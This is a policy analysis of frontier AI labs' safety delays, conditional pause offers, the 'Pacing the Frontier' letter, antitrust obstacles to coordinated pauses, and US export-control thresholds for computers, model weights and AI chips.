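A company selling shares must warn buyers about risks to the shares' value, so Anthropic's draft prospectus shows how it describes safety to investors. In the draft, which Reuters reviewed in September, Anthropic said that new models drive customers' use of its products, and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It also said that the returns on its safety investments were uncertain (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

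In the public version, Anthropic warned that training delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports a similar warning that safety measures may slow the company's progress against rivals and affect its growth. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also said that other developers might not adopt similar measures, and that it makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. This reliance on judgment fits the 2026 record, in which the company's judgment explains its delays better than any published threshold.

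Anthropic did not say in these warnings how much the delay would cost it, but its sales allow a crude estimate. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter. If growth continued at this rate and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16 percent lower than without the delay. The real loss is probably much smaller, since Anthropic continued to sell existing models and released new ones. It could be larger if customers who left for a rival did not come back.

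Anthropic's cloud computing contracts make slow growth riskier. The company owes around $450 billion under them over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. That comes to between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $67 billion at the third-quarter rate. These costs are largely fixed, while customers pay mostly for what they use. The company warned that slower growth could strain its finances.

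Anthropic could still afford a short delay. At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover its cloud payments for two to three years without any revenue, and its share offering raised another $81 billion. In 2023 it had promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause, and by this measure it could. The greater danger is that its rivals would overtake it during a delay.

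On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow frontier development on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves AI. Yet in the same document Anthropic disclosed a delay it had chosen on its own, and a month later it began to slow its use of new models in research. Its conduct was somewhat more restrained than the position he describes. The two are compatible if Anthropic sees a delay of weeks as ordinary preparation and uses "pacing" only for steps that would change who leads.

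Warnings in a prospectus are also a poor measure of what a company believes. Investors can sue over a risk that the company left out, so lawyers have good reason to include every conceivable one. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic even listed the opposite danger, that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place.

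Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the November announcement. Nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the announcement, because a major share index was adding the stock and funds that track the index had to buy it at the close. Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month.

### The sceptics' case

Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot know whether the pretraining delay happened. They did not see the original November date and will not see when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. A company could plan a run for January, later claim it had been planned for November, and take credit for the delay. The author does not accuse Anthropic of doing this and thinks it did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

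The legal risk makes the basic claim fairly credible. It does less to make the details credible, since a court would struggle to determine whether the company had intended to start in November or could have been ready by then. A shortage of computing power or a problem with the data might have delayed the run anyway. To show that safety caused the delay, Anthropic would have to produce internal plans from before the decision and evidence that everything else was ready.

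The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic has not said whether anyone verifies the wait, records which research jobs use a new model, or will publish those records. Such records would be easy to keep, and an outside evaluator could compare the date a model finished training with the date a capability team first used it. The evaluator would also need to examine work that Anthropic had classed as safety research.

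Outsiders could verify more of the Mythos hold, because customers could not buy the model between its announcement in April and its release in June. For the earlier part of the hold, from February to April, they have only Anthropic's word. Outsiders could also check only part of OpenAI's account of its August pause. Hugging Face could confirm the break-in, but not that OpenAI had stopped any training.

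Outsiders with access to Anthropic's internal data could check its training schedule if the company let them and allowed them to publish the answer, so Tech Trenches goes too far in saying that nobody else could audit Anthropic's calendar. METR's staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and Amodei says that embedded evaluators have since begun work. Permission to publish matters because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

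The post also objects to the timing of Anthropic's warnings about AI in 2026, which repeatedly came close to a product launch or a financing event. The author suspects a pattern but admits he can't prove one. Coincidence could reasonably explain the timing, because the releases of 22 September and 9 November were 48 days apart, so any warning between them would have come within 24 days of a launch. The order of the disclosures in October and November is more telling. Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk before the offering, and to the public as an act of responsibility after it. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the company chose which one each audience heard first.

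### Judging the record as a whole

Individual delays are weak evidence of whether a company usually keeps its word, and a list of examples depends on who draws it up. Amodei's October post was a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine things he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated concern for safety. These included its huge computing contracts, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and the promises it dropped in February 2026. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially.

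Only one of Amodei's nine examples, the Mythos hold, delayed a model. Two others directly gave up sales. Anthropic's biological filters are so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against it, and it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control. The rest include support for California's safety law, detailed public reports and a gift of shares to a public benefit fund. These may all have been sacrifices, but most are weak evidence of whether the company would hold back a dangerous model while a rival was catching up. Calvin's list has a similar limitation, since a company could sign large computing contracts and still keep every safety promise it had made.

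Checking conduct against a published promise is a stricter method, but the result can depend on which version of the promise counts. In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4, its next safety level, by the time its models reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not met the original commitment. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to later revisions. Anthropic also said its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4, though it lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that the first version had promised.

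A strict reader of the 2023 text would count this as a broken promise, and a lenient one might give half credit for the thresholds. Someone who used the policy in force in May 2025 would find no breach, because the company had already removed the requirement. An assessor who always used the current text would therefore give a perfect score to a developer that dropped each promise just before it became hard to keep.

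## Offers to pause if rivals also pause

Anthropic's delays in 2026 lasted weeks or months, and the company chose them alone. It has also said it expects it would pause if its competitors verifiably paused too, which could allow a longer stop. A conditional pause works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, because the developer offers more restraint if others join. If they refuse, it continues at its normal pace.

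### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic made such an offer in *When AI builds itself*, an essay of 4 June 2026 about AI systems that could one day design and train their own successors. It wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. It imagined ways to verify that developers everywhere had stopped and that no bad actor was secretly using the pause to get ahead. If these existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

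Anthropic did not name the companies or countries that would have to join. It said a meaningful pause would involve "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", all stopping under the same conditions. Two American companies and one Chinese company might meet that description. But the offer itself refers to "other developers at or near the frontier", which could mean all of them. If so, Anthropic could continue if even one capable company kept going.

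Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it specified none of these. The offer is worded as a forecast ("we expect"), whereas the company's written policy on its lead uses the word "commit". The offer does cover a case that the policy leaves out, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless, but only if the careless company agrees to stop.

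According to the essay, a pause by one company alone "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company leads without starting wider deliberation.

### What other leaders have said

Leaders of other companies have endorsed the general idea without offering comparable terms. In July, OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Neither remark commits OpenAI to stop if others do.

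In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing companies could discuss joint limits. Miller (2026) recounts in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Altman soon added that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. This was firmer than his earlier statements, but it concerned when talks could begin and did not specify what would make OpenAI stop.

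### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made a very different promise in its 2018 Charter because it worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

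Under this promise, OpenAI would stop competing and help the other project, which would carry on. The promise doesn't require anyone else to hold back, so a third company's refusal would not release OpenAI. This avoids the main weakness of a conditional pause. But it would do less than a pause to slow progress, because the leading project might go faster with OpenAI's help.

The even-chance threshold makes the trigger look easier to apply than it is. The Charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival shares the right values and to estimate the rival's chance of success. The rival must also be ahead. If OpenAI gives a rival a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 70 percent, the rival has passed the threshold, but OpenAI can say that it expects to build AGI first. If the rival had adopted the same clause and was equally confident in itself, neither company would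 step aside. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, so the clause would apply only after the company had fallen short of another of its aims.

OpenAI continued to cite the clause for some years. *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the features that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome. But Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new statement of principles had dropped the promise. The Charter page still carried the original wording in June. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the clause, and it is unclear from the public record whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

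### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone could understand or control and that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

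The letter doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to pause later (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter's vagueness helped it attract signatures but makes it hard to act on. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a report on the same problem by the think tank Institute for Progress, notes that "pacing" could cover many different policies.

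A first-day copy of the list, posted online by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison reports that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now at Safe Superintelligence. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's company was conspicuously absent (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

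He also cites Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The estimate is rough because it uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, so the letter is better evidence of the views of the people who run the research than of the workforce as a whole. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

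Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse, which begins by praising the bridge's effect on commuting. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter played down the situation and that its opening sentence should have been stronger. He still defended it because he thought franker wording would have drawn fewer signatures.

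### One refusal releases everyone

In the small game from earlier, each developer got 3 if both were careful and 1 if both were fast, while a lone fast developer got 4 and its careful rival got 0. A binding agreement to pause only if both sign rules out the outcome where one gets 4 and the other gets 0. Signing can then only help, because a developer that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs and still gets 1 if its rival refuses.

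With more than two developers, the incentive to join depends on how many must join for the pause to take effect. Suppose there are three, and each gets 3 if all pause and 1 if all race. If two pause while the third races, the third gets 4 and the others get 0. If all three must join, a developer that refuses cancels the pause and gets 1 instead of 3, so it has good reason to sign. If two are enough, the third does better by staying out and getting 4. Requiring all three to join therefore discourages free-riding by developers that want the pause. But it also lets any developer that doesn't want the pause block it, for instance one that expects to win the race and values racing at 3.5.

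Many parties could block a conditional pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, while the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A government that wants to win can stop its companies from joining a pause even if their leaders are willing.

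One way around a veto is to start with fewer members. Amodei's September plan put coordination among laboratories in democratic countries before any agreement with China. But Amodei estimated that an American pause of six to 12 months would use up the whole American lead if Chinese developers kept up their speed. The other way is regulation, though a national law can't bind a company abroad. Amodei called regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes to attack it.

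### A pause is hard to observe

Developers that agree to stop need to know that the others have stopped. Anthropic considers checking this much harder than monitoring weapons, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other purposes. The incentive to cheat is also enormous, since whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify restraint in a complex technology, but adds that such arrangements took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

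How long a pause can be trusted depends on how much computing a cheating developer could hide. As an invented example, suppose a developer promises to use its data centres only to serve existing customers, but inspectors can't account for 6 units of computing a month. If training a new frontier model takes 60 units, the developer could train one secretly in ten months, so a three-month pause would be fairly safe but a year-long one would not. If better methods halved the computing needed, the safe period would shrink to less than five months. Spreading a training run over many months might be impractical, but some limit of this kind applies to any imperfect inspection.

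The parties also have to agree on which work must stop. An agreement that covered only pretraining would let companies keep improving and selling their existing models, as Anthropic did during its own delay. The letter is about automated AI development, much of which is existing models doing research inside a company, where outsiders see almost none of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Inspectors would then have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work, often on the same chips.

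Evaluators inside each company could see more than outside inspectors, but a foreign rival would still have to trust them. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures. Early preparation would take few resources and would let a pause start sooner if the two governments ever agreed to one.

### An agreement among competitors may be illegal

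Companies that solved both problems could still break American antitrust law by agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by explaining why they were needed. An agreement to limit output is a standard example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Felstead (2026) argues that a court could see a coordinated pause as such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

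Felstead tests this on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which includes the details that Anthropic left out. Under the scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models once they are notified. They resume when they have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves.

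| Version of the scheme | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have made no agreement |
| Each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The companies formally agree to pause | High, because a court could condemn the agreement per se |

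Firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for cheating help make a pause work, but they would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. OpenAI's Charter clause could run into similar legal trouble, since it provides for agreements under which OpenAI would stop competing with a rival.

The companies might not win under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale. He thinks the prospect of years in court and triple damages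 may deter companies anyway.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance, and they cite the July letter as an early sign of coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

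Public endorsements of an essay are weak evidence of an agreement, because the leaders named no date, model or limit. The plaintiffs may have stronger evidence in a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though much depends on what that work was. Whatever the outcome, the case shows that a conditional offer to pause carries a legal risk that a unilateral delay does not, because rivals can accept the offer.

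Lawyers and companies have proposed several forms of protection:

- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Felstead favours this, and the two agencies had already opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors.
- A company could use the Justice Department's existing business-review process to ask about a specific plan. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this route for well-defined safety projects.
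- Congress could grant an exemption. AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad one that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.
- Congress could require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but also the least likely soon.

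Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the big companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. He is probably right about sharing information on security flaws, which the agencies approved in a 2014 statement on cyber threats. But Mondaq cautions that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, an existing statute on joint research offers only partial protection. Favorable guidance from federal agencies would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.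 The debate over whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection was still going on in November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

A mandatory rule would address both the legal problem and the domestic veto, while an exemption would address only the legal problem and would let the largest companies decide together how fast their market develops. Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that stop companies from using safety cooperation as a cover for ordinary collusion.

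### Whether the offer means anything

Anthropic may never have to keep its word if a pause needs this many things to go right. Gary Marcus drew that conclusion in June, saying "they want people to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take" (Outlook Business). He linked the offer to Anthropic's plans to sell shares. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering only days before it offered to pause. The offer could even do harm if it gives every developer a respectable reason to wait for the others.

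A developer may be willing to pause but doubt that its rivals are, and an offer to pause can reduce this doubt enough to make talks worthwhile. How much it helps depends on how often an unwilling developer would make the same offer. Suppose a rival initially sees a 30 percent chance that Anthropic is willing, and a willing company would make the offer nine times in ten. The offer raises the rival's estimate to only 39 percent if an unwilling company would make it six times in ten, but to 66 percent if an unwilling company would make it two times in ten. Suppose also that holding talks lowers the rival's payoff by 1, that talks succeed whenever Anthropic is willing, and that a joint pause gives the rival a payoff 2 higher than a race does. Talks are then worth starting only if the estimate is above 50 percent, as it is in the second case.

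In June the offer required very little of Anthropic, which supports Marcus's reading. Later events support the reply somewhat more. Within two months, OpenAI had endorsed a letter asking for the tools that a joint pause would need, and by September it was in talks with two of its main competitors. AI companies then lobbied for an exemption, and four of them now face a lawsuit over what their leaders said. An insincere company would have less reason to accept these burdens, though it could still want an exemption for commercial reasons. The offer may have contributed to these events, but the July break-in at Hugging Face gave the companies a strong separate reason to talk.

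No joint pause has followed, and no company has published terms that another could sign. Anthropic could publish such terms without waiting for a treaty or a waiver. They would state which developers would have to join, which test result would start the pause, what would end it and what inspection Anthropic would accept. Its lawyers might object because of the pending case, but without these terms a rival can't accept the June offer or be blamed for refusing it.

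## Government thresholds that move with rivals' technology

A government can bind a company that would never agree to pause, but governments also have rivals. If a foreign supplier will sell what an American company may not, the American restriction costs sales and may protect nobody. Officials have therefore tied some thresholds to what others can already build. The United States did this with computers starting in the 1990s and with AI models in 2025, and the same reasoning appears in its dispute over selling AI chips to China. The European Union defines its most heavily regulated AI models by comparing them with the most advanced ones.

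### Export limits on computers

Powerful computers can help a country design nuclear weapons and break codes, so the United States requires exporters to get a licence before selling them to certain countries. For years it measured their power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which officials calculated from a machine's design rather than by timing it on real work. Under a system introduced in 1996, exporters needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan. They needed one to sell computers above a threshold to China, India and Russia, and they could sell almost nothing to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

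| Date | Threshold for countries such as China and Russia (MTOPS) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | About 200 | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | About 140-fold |
| By December 2001 | 85,000 | 3-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

*Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. The 1993 figure in the table is calculated from that ratio.

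Since November 1997 the President has had to justify each increase in the threshold to Congress, covering how widely other countries already sell computers that fall between the old and new thresholds, every military use of such computers, and how those uses affect national security. Congress therefore treated foreign competition as one consideration among several.

GAO repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. One early revision relied heavily on a Stanford University study. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony summarising a September 1998 report, found that American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign competitors in the countries concerned. Foreign suppliers did not seem to offer computers above 2,000 MTOPS there without restriction. The government planned another increase in July 1999, arguing that some machines were "widely available" and their export "uncontrollable".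 In February 2000 GAO told Congress that it could not assess this claim, because no law or regulation contained either term and the government had not clearly defined them.

The increase of January 2002 began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Industry representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would capture the Chinese market unless the threshold rose. Such a server came close to 190,000 MTOPS, so the new threshold matched a product the industry expected to sell. The President's report named ten companies that would make these servers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making them. Of the rest, some had no plans to start before 2003 and others had no plans at all.

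The Commerce Department could have checked the industry's forecast with a foreign availability assessment, a formal study of whether foreign suppliers sell enough products of comparable quality to make an American control ineffective. Officials told GAO they had not done one because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said the department lacked the resources.

The United States had raised its threshold to keep up with foreign competitors, but they were behind it and, by then, more tightly regulated. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated their controls, still had a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS. The American threshold was almost seven times as high. Japan, the other leading exporter, had sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001.

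The State Department conceded that the justification for the increase had shortcomings, but argued that the control was ineffective because countries could link small computers into a powerful cluster. Three machines rated at 70,000 MTOPS each would have fallen below the old threshold of 85,000, but their combined rating would have been 210,000. However, a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that clusters did not offer capabilities comparable to those of a single large machine, and GAO reported that they were hard to operate. The President's report mentioned neither the State Department's argument nor the Defense Department's doubts.

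The computer threshold did poorly on the four questions about whether a rule holds under pressure. The law required the President to discuss foreign availability but did not say how much availability would justify an increase, so the rule had no definite trigger. The executive branch judged the evidence and relied on companies that wanted to sell. Defence officials told GAO that the market and what the administration thought it could control had determined the level, rather than what the computers could do for a foreign military. Yet a 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that a computer of just 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapons designers.

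The control also seems to have stopped few sales. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China. A licence requirement can still help when officials approve nearly everything, because it lets them attach conditions and may discourage suspicious buyers from applying. But those conditions proved difficult to enforce in China, and more than 700 checks on how buyers used their computers were outstanding.

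The reporting requirement allowed GAO to audit the justification, but did not stop the President from raising the threshold with an inadequate report. In 2002, GAO suggested that Congress require full compliance before any further change to the threshold, because the departments had ignored its earlier recommendations. Four years later the government had adopted a new measure, Weighted TeraFlops, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the justification did not fully meet the law's requirements.

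### A control on model weights that open models could lift

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States applied similar reasoning to AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the control covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into a model.

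A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in a list of favoured countries. BIS would normally have refused licences for other countries. The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced in data centres using controlled American chips.

BIS did not control published weights because American export law does not cover published technology. A closed model could then have needed a licence while anyone could download a better one, so the rule exempted closed models less advanced than the best open-weight model. National Law Review explains that a developer could classify its closed model itself by comparing it with a published one, or ask BIS to classify it.

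Suppose developers rank models by the number of operations used to train them. In this example, which uses invented figures, the best open model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and an American company has two closed models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶. A Chinese company then publishes an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶.

| | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|
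| Best open model | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Level above which a closed model is controlled | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Closed model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Free |
| Closed model at 4 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |

The Chinese release frees the smaller American model from control without any decision by BIS. It also loosens the rule for companies that build on open models. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a model derived from an open one became subject to control only if the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open model. In the example, the release raises that limit from 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

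This exemption is easier to justify than most relaxing clauses. The control was meant to keep capable weights out of certain countries, and once the weights of a comparable model are online, those countries can download them. Publication is also easy to verify, unlike a rival's internal safeguards. But the control could only loosen as open models improved, because nobody can recall published weights. An American company could have exempted one of its own closed models from the control by publishing another just as capable. The exemption did not depend on safeguards, so a dangerous open release would have loosened the control as much as a harmless one.

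Ranking the models could have caused disputes. The operations used to train a model are fairly easy to count but are a poor guide to its ability, since better methods can produce a stronger model with less computation. Comparing abilities directly would be more meaningful, but the results would depend on the tests, and a developer classifying its own model would have had a reason to choose tests on which the open model did well.

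The Trump administration declared the rule rescinded before any of this could test it, and no open-weight release played a part in that decision. The announcement came in a BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), two days before the 15 May 2025 deadline for companies to comply with the rule's main requirements. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, links the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies.

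The rule remained in the regulations after the Commerce Department declared it rescinded. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the press release was a rule, which the department would have had to submit to Congress. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) that it was, because it announced that the department would not enforce the existing rule. The law firm Pillsbury notes that GAO treated the planned rescission separately, as a step the department had not yet completed. The department had sent a draft of new chip export rules for review in February 2026, but Tom's Hardware reports that the draft then disappeared from the government's tracking system without explanation.

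BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists replaces that control. As written, the exemption for closed models had one of the clearest triggers of any rule about rivals, since anyone could see whether a developer had published a model. But the government abandoned the whole control before anyone lost a sale because of it, and took 18 months to complete the formal removal.

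### Selling AI chips to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The debate over selling China the H200, which AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) describes as one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, centers on how far Chinese chipmakers have progressed. Supporters of sales argue that Chinese chips are now good enough that a ban would hand the market to Chinese companies, which would use the revenue to improve. Opponents argue that Chinese companies still can't make enough good chips, so each H200 sold adds to the computing power available to Chinese AI developers.

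The dispute depends largely on how many chips China can make, so both sides can accept the same facts about the best Chinese chip. Suppose Chinese developers want computing power equal to a million H200s, prefer the H200 to domestic chips, and can buy 500,000 H200s. The table gives all chip quantities in H200 equivalents.

| | Chinese makers can supply 300,000 | Chinese makers can supply 1 million |
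|---|---|---|
| Total without H200 sales | 300,000 | 1 million |
| Total with H200 sales | 800,000 | 1 million |
| Sales that Chinese makers lose | None | 500,000 |

In the first case, selling H200s more than doubles China's supply and takes no sales from its chipmakers. In the second, it adds no computing power and halves the chipmakers' sales. The supporters' argument is strongest when Chinese production is plentiful. A good Chinese chip doesn't help their case much if factories can make only small numbers of it. The old foreign availability assessment for computers covered both quality and quantity, which is the right test here too.

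Another way to decide is to compare the H200 with America's own best chips. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that existing restrictions apply only to the most advanced chips, and quotes President Trump calling sales of the others "a good thing". This standard loosens whenever American companies build a better top chip, even if China makes no progress. Suppose the best American chip scores 10, the best Chinese chip 4, and an older American chip 8. If a new American chip scores 20, the older one falls from 80 to 40 percent of the best and may seem safe to sell, though it still scores twice as high as China's best chip.

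Government approvals have not yet led to many sales. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his account covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. The low number means that relaxing the rule had changed little in its first months. It doesn't settle the argument about Chinese production, because it could result from the terms of the licences, China's own policies or a lack of demand.

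Kessler later tried to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which cites three unnamed people. If that is right, the official responsible for judging each sale was also pressing his staff to allow it. The government has not said publicly how good or plentiful Chinese chips must become before it allows exports of a particular American chip. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an approval reflects new evidence about China or a change of mind in Washington.

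In November 2026 the government also tightened the rules on renting chips. A Chinese company that can't import a chip may be able to use one over the internet in a data centre in another country. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know provides computing power above a set limit to companies based in China and other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's power. That equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats. Linked data centres count together, so two that each rented 400 H200s to Chinese companies would exceed the limit.

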